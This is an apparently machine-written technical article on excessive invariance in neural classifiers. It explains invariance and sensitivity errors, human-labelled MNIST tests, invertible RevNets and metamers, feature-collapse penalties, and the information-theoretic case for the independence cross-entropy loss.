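# Training objectives that penalize excessive invariance in classifiers

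## What excessive invariance is and how its errors are measured

A classifier is excessively invariant when its output stays the same even though the input has changed enough to deserve a different label. For example, it might still output 3 after someone redraws a handwritten 3 as an 8. Most research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a classifier err, concerns the opposite fault, in which a change too slight to matter to a person changes the output. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) drew attention to excessive invariance and proposed a training loss to reduce it. Other researchers have since tried generative models, training examples edited so that their true label changes, and forms of adversarial training that address both faults at once.

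### Classifiers, labels and perturbations

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and outputs one class from a fixed list. A neural network first computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_C for C classes, and the network outputs the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum:

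pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over a set of labelled examples. The loss depends only on this probability, so two networks that rely on different parts of an image can have the same loss.

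A classifier's output is right if it matches the true label, which comes from an outside source called the oracle, written O(x). In practice, the oracle is a person or a majority of several people. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) also lets the oracle return a "garbage" label for inputs that belong to no class, such as a scribble among digits.

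An image has hundreds or thousands of pixel values, but a classifier may have only ten possible outputs, so many inputs must share each output. The set of all inputs that produce the same output is the pre-image of that output. The output can be either the final label or the full list of logits. Having identical logits is the stricter condition because it guarantees the same label, whereas inputs with the same label usually have different logits. A classifier should give every way of writing a 3 the same label, so a large pre-image is not itself a fault. The invariance is excessive when one pre-image contains inputs that the oracle labels differently.

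Researchers measure the size of a change to an input with a norm. The l0 norm counts the pixels that changed, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The inputs within distance ε of an input x form a norm ball of radius ε, and a norm-bounded perturbation is a change to x that keeps it inside the ball. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an l-infinity radius of 0.3 means each pixel can change by up to 0.3.

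Adversarial training uses such balls to make a classifier steadier. For each training image x with label y, a search looks inside the ball for the perturbation δ that raises the loss L the most, and the network then trains on the perturbed image with the original label:

minimise over the weights: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Keeping the label y assumes that no change inside the ball alters the true label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at the usual l-infinity radius of 8/255. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test images under a standard set of attacks. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 judged whether the attacked images still fitted their original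 labels, and 727 did not. Because of how the images were judged, the count is rough, but it is too large to be explained by a few odd images.

### Invariance errors and sensitivity errors

Let f be a classifier, x an input that it labels correctly, and x′ an altered version of x. The two errors are then:

- invariance error: O(x′) ≠ O(x), but f(x′) = f(x)
- sensitivity error: O(x′) = O(x), but f(x′) ≠ f(x)

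*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both errors with a single handwritten 3. Adding faint noise leaves the 3 readable to any person, but the network outputs 5, which is a sensitivity error. Adding a few strokes to close the loops turns the 3 into an 8, but the network still outputs 3, which is an invariance error. Even a small edit can change the digit, as in an example from Tramèr and colleagues where changing 20 of the image's 784 pixels turns a 3 into a 5.

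Sensitivity errors are also called "perturbation-based". In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) call sensitivity errors "fickle" and invariance errors "obstinate". Other work on language uses "over-sensitive" and "over-stable" for the two types.

The definitions also differ in what they count as an invariance error. Tramèr and colleagues require x′ to lie within a fixed distance of x. Without that limit, invariance errors would be trivial to produce, because any ordinary 3 that the classifier misclassifies as an 8 would count as one for every 8 in the dataset. Jacobsen and colleagues set no limit on distance, but they mostly require identical logits or internal activations, which a chance misclassification does not produce.

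Sensitivity errors are hard to measure because their definition depends on the oracle. The usual definition replaces the condition O(x′) = O(x) with a norm bound, so it counts a classifier as wrong even when it correctly changes its output because a perturbation within the bound turned a 3 into an 8. Two recent papers restore the condition. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines adversarial perturbations to exclude those that change the true label. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) distinguishes attacks that preserve the true label from those that change it, and notes that the standard robust error is only an upper bound on a classifier's vulnerability to label-preserving changes.

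A low rate of sensitivity errors is not evidence of a low rate of invariance errors, or vice versa. In the extreme case, a classifier that outputs the same class for every input never makes a sensitivity error, but its output also never changes when the true label does.

### The two-spheres example

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, devised a task in which a formula gives the true label, so no human has to judge it. Every data point lies on one of two spheres with a common centre, and the classifier must identify which one. One version that Jacobsen and colleagues used has 100 dimensions and radii of 1 and 10. The label depends only on the point's distance from the centre, √(x₁² + … + x₁₀₀²), so a classifier can label every point correctly by comparing that distance with the midpoint, 5.5.

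A classifier that leaves out the last coordinate and compares √(x₁² + … + x₉₉²) with 5.5 almost never makes a mistake on randomly chosen points. On the inner sphere each squared coordinate averages 0.01, so the remaining 99 give a norm of about 0.995. On the outer sphere each averages 1, so they give about 9.95. Both norms are far from the threshold. The classifier mislabels an outer point only if the last coordinate exceeds √(100 − 30.25), or about 8.35, in absolute value. A typical coordinate on that sphere has a size of about 1, and fewer than one in 10²⁶ random draws would produce such a point. Jacobsen and colleagues ran a classifier of this kind on the spheres task with millions of points, and its accuracy was perfect.

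Suppose the first 99 coordinates of an inner point have norm 0.995 and its last coordinate is 0.1. Raising only the last coordinate to 9.95 changes the point's distance from the centre to √(0.99 + 99), which is 10 to two decimal places. The point is now on the outer sphere, so its true label has changed, but the classifier still computes 0.995 and outputs "inner". If every inner point in the test set is moved this way, the classifier gets the original outer points right and all the moved ones wrong, so its accuracy is the same as random guessing.

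The same flaw also causes sensitivity errors. If a point on the outer sphere moves along the surface until nearly all its length lies in the last coordinate, its true label stays the same but the classifier's output changes from "outer" to "inner". This path can end at the same point that was reached earlier from the inner sphere. That point is an invariance error or a sensitivity error depending on where the path began, and Jacobsen and colleagues show that this holds generally when there is no limit on the distance moved.

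Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, attacked a classifier that ignored 10 of 500 coordinates, keeping every altered point on one of the two spheres. Invariance attacks succeeded only from the inner sphere and sensitivity attacks only from the outer one. A tester who tried only sensitivity attacks on inner points would have found no errors.

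Test accuracy doesn't reveal the fault because test points come from the same distribution as training points, and points whose whole length lies in one coordinate almost never occur in that distribution. Cross-entropy training does little to correct the fault for a similar reason. If 99 coordinates already give the correct label a probability near 1 on every training point, learning to use the hundredth would barely lower the loss.

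Training can produce a classifier that comes close to ignoring a coordinate of its input. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network's decision boundary has the form Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, where z is a rotated copy of the input. It classifies every point correctly only if every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. A coefficient below that range gives its direction too little weight, and a coefficient of zero ignores the direction altogether. After training on a million points, most of the 500 coefficients were outside the range, yet the network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. With an unlimited supply of fresh training points, the same architecture learned all the coefficients correctly, so more data fixed the problem in this simple case.

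### Four kinds of measurement

Outside toy problems, no formula gives the true label, so to measure an invariance error researchers need an altered input and some reason to believe that its label has changed. They have found four ways to get these, and measurements made in different ways are not interchangeable.

The most direct test of a pre-image is to hold the logits fixed and change what the image shows. In invertible networks, one can sample inputs with exactly the same logits. For ordinary networks, *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) uses a looser variant that fixes only the confidence in the original class. Its algorithm starts from a source image and steps towards a target image of another class. At each step it computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest, and removes the part of the step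 that lies along it, so that the confidence hardly changes. It then makes a small correction to restore any lost confidence. On a standard network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the algorithm turned an image of a goose into what any person would call a Scottish terrier, while the network's confidence in "goose" stayed very high throughout.

That result establishes that one region of high confidence contains both pictures, but it does not measure how often the network misses a modest, meaningful edit. The final images are also extremely close to the real target photographs. For the standard network, the largest pixel difference averaged 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the network labels a nearly untouched photograph of a terrier "goose", that is just as much a sensitivity error around the terrier. The method also shows that a path of high confidence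 connects the source and final images, since confidence in the source class averaged 0.96 along the straight line between them.

A good score on this test also doesn't guarantee correct final labels. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Engstrom and colleagues in which it was hard to find inputs with different true labels and nearly equal logits for adversarially trained models. But logits can differ clearly and still produce the same wrong label, so a model can pass this test and fail when its outputs are compared with new human labels for the images.

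For text, word substitutions meant to flip the correct label can be generated automatically with little effort. The most common method is the antonym attack, which replaces a word with its antonym. Chen and colleagues give the example of two questions that both ask for the difference between analog and digital systems, which a language model correctly marks as duplicates. Changing "difference" to "sameness" in one question means they are no longer duplicates, but the model's confidence that they are rises from 92.2% to 97.6%. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model appears to make this error. It can include correct answers, because the swap does not always change the label. For example, a premise that the weather is great and we should go out and have fun still implies that we should do something outdoors when "great" is changed to "bad". A model that keeps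 its output is correct, but the attack is counted as a success. Chen and colleagues chose tasks and classes where a swap usually does change the label, but they report no human relabelling of the swapped sentences, so their rates are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often each model makes the error.

A test set with a shortcut removed measures excessive invariance indirectly. The experimenter adds an easy clue to the class to every training image, then removes or scrambles it at test time, as in the shiftMNIST benchmark. If accuracy falls sharply, the network had been relying on the clue and had learned to ignore much of the digit itself. The mistakes on such a test are not invariance errors as defined above, because the output changes while the digit and its true label stay the same. They are evidence of invariance to the digit's shape, but only with respect to the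 clue the experimenter planted. The advantage of this kind of test is that the labels are certain.

Human-relabelled images match the definition most closely, because people confirm that the label has changed. But they are slow and expensive to make, and the sets are small.

### The human-labelled MNIST set

Tramèr and colleagues built and released the main set of this kind from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale. They drew 100 test images at random. For each one, a program searched the training images of other digits, rotating them by up to 20 degrees, shifting them by up to 6 pixels, slanting them and resizing them, to find the version that differed from the test image in the fewest pixels. For an 8, this might be a 3. The program marked the pixels where the two differed by more than half the brightness range, grouped them into clusters,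 and applied every combination of clusters to the 8. A generative model, trained to produce digits of a given class, then scored the candidates to find the smallest edit that turned the 8 into a 3. The successfully edited images, called the l0 examples, differ from the originals in 25.9 pixels on average.

For the l-infinity examples, the program blended the test image towards an aligned image of another digit, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 in one version and 0.4 in another. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in a pixel editor. None of these procedures uses the classifier being tested, so one set of human labels can be used for every model, but the images are not the worst case for any model.

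Forty people then labelled the images. Each saw 100 digits, half of them unmodified and half altered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a label and that label differed from the original. All evaluators agreed on 98 of 100 unmodified images, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. The program often failed to change the human label. It succeeded on 55% of the l0 examples, 21% of the l-infinity examples at 0.3 and 37% at 0.4, whereas hand editing at 0.4 succeeded on 88%. Rauter and colleagues also found that the labels this algorithm assigns to its images are unreliable, and had ten people relabel them.

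The l0 counts in the 2020 paper add up to 107 for 100 images: 55 with a newly agreed label, 34 with the old label, and 18 without agreement. The 2019 workshop version reports 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. Probably 48 images met the 70% rule and 55 met a looser one, since the researchers selected images for scoring classifiers by plurality. The published scores fit 55 images, since 44 of 55 is 80% and 31 of 55 is 56%.

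On the l0 examples whose label people had changed, the baseline rate of agreement with people was 80% for an undefended network and 56% for a network adversarially trained at an l-infinity radius of 0.3. Both networks scored 99% on unmodified digits.

| Altered images | Label changed, according to people | Undefended network agrees with people | L-infinity adversarially trained network agrees with people |
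|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| l-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| l-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

A disagreement in this table is not always strictly an invariance error, because a network may output a third digit rather than the original one. The l0 edits can also change single pixels by more than 0.3, which puts the images outside the ball on which the defended network was trained. The gap between 80% and 56% depends on the choice of undefended network, so it should not be read as a fixed effect of adversarial training. In the 2019 workshop version, a different undefended network matched people's labels on only 54% of the l0 examples, slightly below the adversarially trained network. However, Rauter and colleagues found a similar drop when they trained a single architecture both ways and tested it on the hand-made images, with 80.0% agreement after standard training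 and 57.9% after adversarial training.

Training a classifier to be robust within a large norm ball can raise its invariance errors. If the ball around an image of an 8 is wide enough to contain a version redrawn as a 3, adversarial training rewards the network for labeling that 3 an 8. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks at l-infinity radii up to 0.4, and the networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often on the l-infinity examples.

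## Invertible networks and feature maps that keep inputs apart

One way to address excessive invariance is to build a network that preserves all the information in its input. Ordinary networks lose information at almost every layer. The common activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so −1 and −5 both become 0. Pooling layers keep only the maximum or the average of a block of neighbouring values. Once two images produce identical activations at one layer of a feedforward network, every later layer computes the same values for both.

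In an invertible network, every layer has an exact inverse, so anyone who has the output can compute the input. The network therefore loses no information about the input. But the classifier still has to turn the output into a class, and it can ignore part of the output in doing so.

### How a coupling layer works

Most invertible networks consist of coupling layers. A coupling layer splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂. It passes the first part through unchanged and adds a function of the first part to the second:

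y₁ = x₁
y₂ = x₂ + t(x₁)

The function t can be any neural network, even one full of ReLUs, because the inverse doesn't have to undo it. Since y₁ equals x₁, the inverse can compute t(y₁) and subtract it from y₂. This layer, called an additive coupling layer, leaves x₁ unchanged, so the next layer swaps the roles of the two parts. An affine coupling layer also multiplies x₂ by a nonzero scale that depends on x₁, and its inverse subtracts t(y₁) first and then divides by the scale.

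Suppose x₁ and x₂ are single numbers and t(x₁) = x₁². The layer maps (2, 1) to (2, 1 + 4) = (2, 5) and (2, 7) to (2, 7 + 4) = (2, 11). The inverse, x₁ = y₁ and x₂ = y₂ − y₁², maps (2, 5) back to (2, 1) and (2, 11) back to (2, 7), so the layer loses no information.

Now suppose the classifier reads the class from y₁ alone. Both inputs have y₁ = 2, so both get the same output. If the true label depends on x₂, with one class below 4 and another above, then changing (2, 1) to (2, 7) changes the true label but not the output. The network is invertible but still makes an invariance error, because the two inputs differ only in y₂ (5 versus 11), which the classifier ignores.

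### The fully invertible RevNet

Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier, the fully invertible RevNet, in which those ignored coordinates are easy to find. Earlier invertible classifiers, such as the i-RevNet, ended with a non-invertible linear layer that projected the features onto the classes. The fully invertible RevNet drops this layer. An image with d pixel values produces an output z with d coordinates, and C of these serve directly as the logits for the C classes. They call the logits the semantic variables, z_s, and the other d − C coordinates the nuisance variables, z_n. An MNIST image therefore has 10 semantic and 774 nuisance variables. The names describe each group's role in the decision, but the nuisance variables can still carry information about the class, because ordinary cross-entropy training doesn't keep it out.

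The layers combine parts from earlier invertible networks, including additive and affine coupling. For ImageNet, the last step is a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each feature map as a sum of wave patterns. The network predicts the classes from the lowest frequencies. The transform works much like the averaging step at the end of an ordinary network, but it can be inverted.

The design is somewhat less accurate than the better ordinary networks. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's highest-ranked class is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the right class is not among its five highest-ranked.

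| Network | ImageNet top-1 error | ImageNet top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 30.43% | 10.80% |
| Fully invertible RevNet | 29.50% | 11.30% |
| VGG19 | 28.70% | 9.90% |
| i-RevNet, with a final projection | 26.70% | not reported |
| ResNet50 | 24.70% | 7.89% |

The networks differ in depth and design, so the gap of almost five points to ResNet50 can't be attributed to invertibility alone. The i-RevNet is invertible up to its last projection and closes more than half of the gap. On MNIST, the fully invertible RevNet had a test error of 0.39%, so invertibility can have lowered its accuracy only slightly.

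### Metameric sampling

In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to a person. A metamer for a network is an input that produces the same activations as another input. In the fully invertible RevNet, Jacobsen and colleagues could compute metamers exactly. They ran image A through the network and kept its logits, ran image B through and kept its nuisance variables, then joined the two and ran the network backwards:

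x_met = F⁻¹(z_s from A, z_n from B)

The small example above works the same way. The input (2, 1) gives y₁ = 2, and the input (3, 2) gives y₂ = 2 + 9 = 11. Inverting the combined output (2, 11) gives the input (2, 7), which has the same y₁ as (2, 1) and therefore the same class.

On both MNIST and ImageNet, the metamers from networks trained with cross-entropy looked like B. If the logits captured what an image shows, they would have looked like A's class, perhaps drawn in B's style. Almost any image content could go with any set of logits, and on ImageNet the picture changed completely while all 1,000 class probabilities stayed exactly the same. The evidence is a set of sample images, with no success rate or human labels, so "almost any" is Jacobsen and colleagues' own reading of the samples.

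They also tested the method on the two spheres in 100 dimensions, where the true label is certain. A fully invertible RevNet trained on 500,000 points classified every held-out point correctly. Yet in the plane through a data point and its metamer, a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the output. A second classifier, trained on the nuisance variables alone, also reached 100% accuracy and did not show this invariance in the same plane. On MNIST, a classifier trained on the nuisance variables had a test error of 0.34%, compared with 0.39% for the logits. The nuisance variables therefore contained enough information to identify the digit, even though the original classifier's decision did not depend on them. Jacobsen and colleagues used this observation to design a loss that removes class information from the nuisance variables.

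As with the spheres, a metamer is an invariance error when the starting point is A and a sensitivity error when it is B. Which description is more useful depends on how far the metamer lies from B in pixels, and Jacobsen and colleagues do not report that distance. This doubt is stronger for their attack on an ordinary ResNet152, which has no inverse. They used gradient descent to adjust one image until its logits approximately matched another's, and such searches on standard networks tend to stop very close to the starting image.

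### When the inverse fails numerically

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a network can be mathematically invertible and still lose information in practice. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) studies how this happens. In one toy example, each affine layer multiplies x₂ by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. If two inputs start with x₂ = 1 and x₂ = 2, each layer shrinks the gap between them tenfold, to 10⁻¹⁰ after ten layers. Both values are then about 0.14, and standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent so small a difference between them. The computer stores the same number for both inputs, and no inverse can separate them. Inverting the layers also multiplies any rounding error by ten at each layer, which is why the paper calls the problem an exploding inverse.

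Additive layers are safer than affine layers, which have no limit that holds for all inputs on how much they can magnify a difference. Behrmann and colleagues proved that an additive layer and its inverse both have such a limit, provided that t does.

A network can classify accurately even when its inputs cannot be recovered numerically. On CIFAR-10, an affine classifier reached 89.07% accuracy although its reconstruction error was infinite. It shrank small input changes in its most compressed direction to about two trillionths of their size. A comparable additive classifier reached 89.73% accuracy with a reconstruction error of 0.043.

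Classification training does not encourage a network to keep its inverse stable, and it can make the inverse less stable. Behrmann and colleagues trained an invertible network on a regression task whose targets lay almost on a line, so fitting them well required compressing a plane almost into a line. The network became non-invertible in practice. The training pressure that leads an ordinary classifier to discard part of its input can therefore lead an invertible one to compress that part until rounding removes it.

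Adding a small term to the loss repaired the CIFAR-10 classifier. One version of the term picks a random direction, measures how far the output moves when the input is shifted slightly in that direction, and penalises large movements, both for the network and for its inverse. With this version, the affine classifier reached 89.47% accuracy and a reconstruction error of about 0.001, and training took 1.26 times as long. Another version adds a little of the training objective of flow models, which are invertible networks trained to assign probabilities to inputs. That objective contains the logarithm of the factor by which the network stretches each direction, so it heavily penalises factors close to zero. With this version, the classifier reached 89.71% accuracy and a similarly small reconstruction error.

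These repairs act near the training data, but metameric sampling also needs a stable inverse elsewhere, because it combines logits and nuisance variables that may never occur together in a real image. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow, a flow model with affine layers, reconstructed CIFAR-10 images accurately, but its reconstruction error was infinite for 38.9% of Tiny ImageNet images and for all random noise inputs. A Residual Flow, whose design limits stretching everywhere, had no infinite errors on any of the datasets, but such limits also restrict the functions the network can represent.

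### Feature collapse and bounds on distance

A less strict approach leaves the network non-invertible but tries to keep different inputs apart in its features, the activations from which the last layer computes the class. It comes from research on uncertainty, which aims to build networks that can detect inputs unlike their training data. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "feature collapse" for when a network maps such inputs to the same features as ordinary training inputs. As with the spheres, good accuracy can hide this fault. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares two small networks on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents and notes that their test accuracy does not reveal the collapse.

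The requirement that rules out collapse is a bound on distances from both sides. For a feature map h, two constants 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂ and every pair of inputs x and x′:

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

The upper bound limits sensitivity by ensuring that a small change to the input moves the features only a little, while the lower bound limits invariance by requiring a large change to move them by some minimum amount. A function that returns the same value for every input satisfies the upper bound but breaks the lower one. Reading y₁ alone in the coupling example does the same, because (2, 1) and (2, 7) are 6 apart but have the same features. An exploding inverse is a milder form of this failure, in which L₁ is positive but almost zero.

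The method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, called DUQ, learns a central point for each class in feature space. For each class c it computes a score K_c between 0 and 1 that falls as the features of x move away from that class's centre. The class with the highest score is the output, and a low highest score signals an unfamiliar input. To discourage collapse, the training loss includes a two-sided gradient penalty:

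λ · [ ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1 ]²

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how fast the summed scores change as the input changes, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty grows as the squared length of the gradient moves away from 1 in either direction. A one-sided penalty, which applies only above 1, allows a constant function, and in the crescents test it left the network certain about points far from any training data.

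The two-sided penalty is much weaker than the lower bound above. The sum of the scores is a single number, so its gradient is a single direction in the space of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the network can still ignore changes perpendicular to that direction. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their argument for the penalty speculative and acknowledge that collapse still seems mathematically possible.

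The penalty's effect varied with its weight and the datasets. The standard score for this task, AUROC, is the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher certainty than a random unfamiliar one. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar data, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.2% to 93.2%, and an epoch of training took 103 seconds instead of 27. With clothing images as the familiar data and MNIST digits as the unfamiliar data, a weight of 0.05 raised AUROC from 0.948 to 0.955, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 0.932.

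Van Amersfoort and colleagues also describe a case where it is unclear how sensitive a network should be. The data have two features, x₁ and x₂, both usually within a few units of zero, and the label depends only on the sign of x₁. A new input arrives with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1,000. If x₂ is a medical measurement, a good system should notice the extreme value. If x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet, the system should ignore it. The training data can't show which case applies, because x₂ is irrelevant to the label in both. A penalty that forces the network to be sensitive to every feature will be wrong in the second case, and it makes accurate classification harder.

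Several later methods replace the gradient penalty with spectral normalization, which takes less computation. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, so dividing the matrix by its spectral norm caps the stretching at 1. The technique depends on residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that the layer computes x + g(x). If g magnifies differences by at most c, and c is below 1, the layer keeps every distance between 1 − c and 1 + c times its original size. With c = 0.5, one layer can at worst halve a distance, but ten layers can shrink it to about a thousandth, so the guarantee weakens quickly with depth.

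SNGP and DDU both work this way. SNGP replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose certainty falls with distance from the training data. DDU, from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), instead measures how dense the training features are around those of a new input. That paper found that spectral normalization was much faster and more stable in training than the gradient penalty.

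In practice, networks often break the conditions for the guarantee. SNGP normalizes only the convolutions, but most image networks also contain batch normalization layers, which rescale the activations. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) measured these layers in trained networks and found that they could magnify differences up to about 12 times. When c is above 1, the lower bound 1 − c is negative and guarantees nothing. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) confirmed that combining residual connections with spectral normalization reduces collapse, and attributed most of the effect to the residual connections. It also tested a loss term that rewards the network when a decoder can rebuild the input from its features. Even with that term, some features that did not help separate the classes collapsed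 completely in toy examples.

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) make a broader criticism in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. They tested DUQ, SNGP, DDU and a reconstruction method on corrupted images and driving scenes. The methods detected unfamiliar data well, but when the test images moved gradually away from the training data, the uncertainty scores were poor indicators of whether the network's outputs were right. For some of the methods, the strength of the regularization was only weakly related to performance, which casts some doubt on the idea that these methods work because they preserve distances.

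Postels and colleagues also point out that the bounds depend on the choice of distance, which for spectral normalization is the l2 norm. Tramèr and colleagues show why this matters for invariance errors. They replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an l2 norm of 19, and then added imperceptible random noise of the same norm to the original photograph. A lower bound in the l2 norm requires the same minimum separation for both changes, although only the pineapple changes the label. Even when the features separate the goldfinch from the pineapple, the last layer can discard the difference, as happens in the classifier that uses only y₁. The DUQ experiments tested the detection of unfamiliar data and did not include edits that change the label, so they are only indirect evidence about invariance errors.

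### What adversarial training does to internal features

Adversarial training was designed to make outputs steadier, but it also makes it easier to reconstruct an image from a network's features. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used gradient descent to change a source image until its features in a ResNet-50, taken just before the last layer, were close to those of a target image. The result looked like the target if the network had been adversarially trained at an l2 radius of 3, but still looked like the source if the network had been trained normally. The adversarially trained network gave this result even for targets from classes it had never seen in training.

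When Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the source image could change, its features in the robust network could not come close to the target's until the limit was far larger than 3, the radius of the training ball. The result was therefore not just a side effect of the network's stability inside that ball. Robust training also lowered accuracy, from 76.13% to 57.90% on ImageNet and from 98.01% to 92.39% on a simplified version with nine broad classes.

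Engstrom and colleagues judged the images by eye, whereas Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested human recognition in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from white noise, so that the starting image would not favour any class, and adjusted it until its activations at a chosen layer matched those of a natural image. They accepted a match only if it was far closer than the match between random pairs of images and the network gave both images the same class. About 20 people in each experiment then sorted the images into 16 categories, where guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

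For ten standard networks, people recognised metamers from the early layers well, but did little better than guessing on those from the latest layers. Networks trained without labels had the same problem, so cross-entropy on labels cannot be its only cause. Adversarial training made the metamers significantly more recognisable in every vision network tested, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. People still recognised metamers from late layers less reliably than natural images, even with only 16 categories to choose from, which made the task easier.

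More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of the same architecture and found that one had much more recognisable metamers, though both were about equally robust. Other networks also usually failed to recognise a network's metamers, unless that network was adversarially trained. Standard networks therefore seem to have many invariances of their own that the task does not require, and adversarial training removes some of them.

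Most late-layer metamers of standard networks look like noise, which limits how much they can show about invariance errors. A person would call such an image garbage rather than give it a new class, and Tramèr and colleagues exclude garbage from their definition. Passing the metamer test also proves little about a model's final decision because, as Feather and colleagues note, a model that copied its input would pass. A newer method, *MAME*, uses human perceptual feedback to guide the search for metamers.

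These findings seem to conflict with the human-labelled MNIST results, where adversarially trained networks agreed with people less often after the digits had changed. Part of the explanation is that the training balls on MNIST were wide enough to contain some digits whose true label had changed, whereas Engstrom and colleagues compared the features of images much further apart. In the ImageNet example, swapping the goldfinch for a pineapple took an l2 change of 19, far outside the radius of 3 that they used.

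The other part is the last step, from logits to class. Suppose an image of an 8 has logits of 9 for "8" and 1 for "3", and redrawing it as a 3 changes them to 6 and 5. The logits differ a lot, so a search for images with matching logits would not return this pair, but the classifier still outputs 8 for both.

In *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020) explain theoretically how features can keep information that the classifier does not use. Because training adjusts the weights in noisy steps, they define effective information as the information about the input that would survive a certain amount of noise in the weights. By their analysis, adversarial training lowers effective information, even when the noise-free features still allow a good reconstruction of the image. In line with this, they found that a new linear layer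 did better on adversarially trained features than on standard ones when the new task was sufficiently different from the original. The new layer could use details that the features had kept but the first task did not need. They also reconstructed images from features computed with noisy weights, to show what the classifier relies on. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, these images suggested that it strongly associated green with frogs.

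## The independence cross-entropy loss and its guarantee

If green alone identifies every frog in the training set, learning the shape of a frog as well barely lowers a network's cross-entropy. Jacobsen and colleagues explained this weakness with information theory and designed the independence cross-entropy loss to counter it. The loss keeps ordinary cross-entropy on the logits and adds a penalty when the class can be predicted from the nuisance variables, which are the output coordinates not used in the decision. Their theorem describes what the logits contain when the test data differ from the training data. The first published proof contained a mistake, and even the corrected theorem does not rule out invariance errors.

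### Why cross-entropy stops rewarding new features

The entropy of the label, H(y), is the average number of bits needed to specify it. For ten equally common digits it is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Knowing the logits z_s reduces this uncertainty to the conditional entropy H(y|z_s), and the size of the reduction is the mutual information:

I(y; z_s) = H(y) − H(y|z_s)

Average cross-entropy can't fall below H(y|z_s), because no output probabilities do better on average than the true probabilities of each label given the logits. Therefore, in the same units:

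I(y; z_s) ≥ H(y) − average cross-entropy

Lowering the cross-entropy raises this lower bound on the label information in the logits, but the bound cannot exceed the label entropy H(y). Suppose a digit classifier reaches an average cross-entropy of 0.01 nats, or about 0.014 bits. Its logits then contain at least 3.31 of the 3.32 bits in H(y). Using another feature can raise the bound by at most 0.014 bits, however well that feature identifies the digit.

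The training signal also shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct class. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to that class's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives to the class. Its magnitude falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. Once the network can classify an example confidently using one feature, that example contributes little to learning any other feature.

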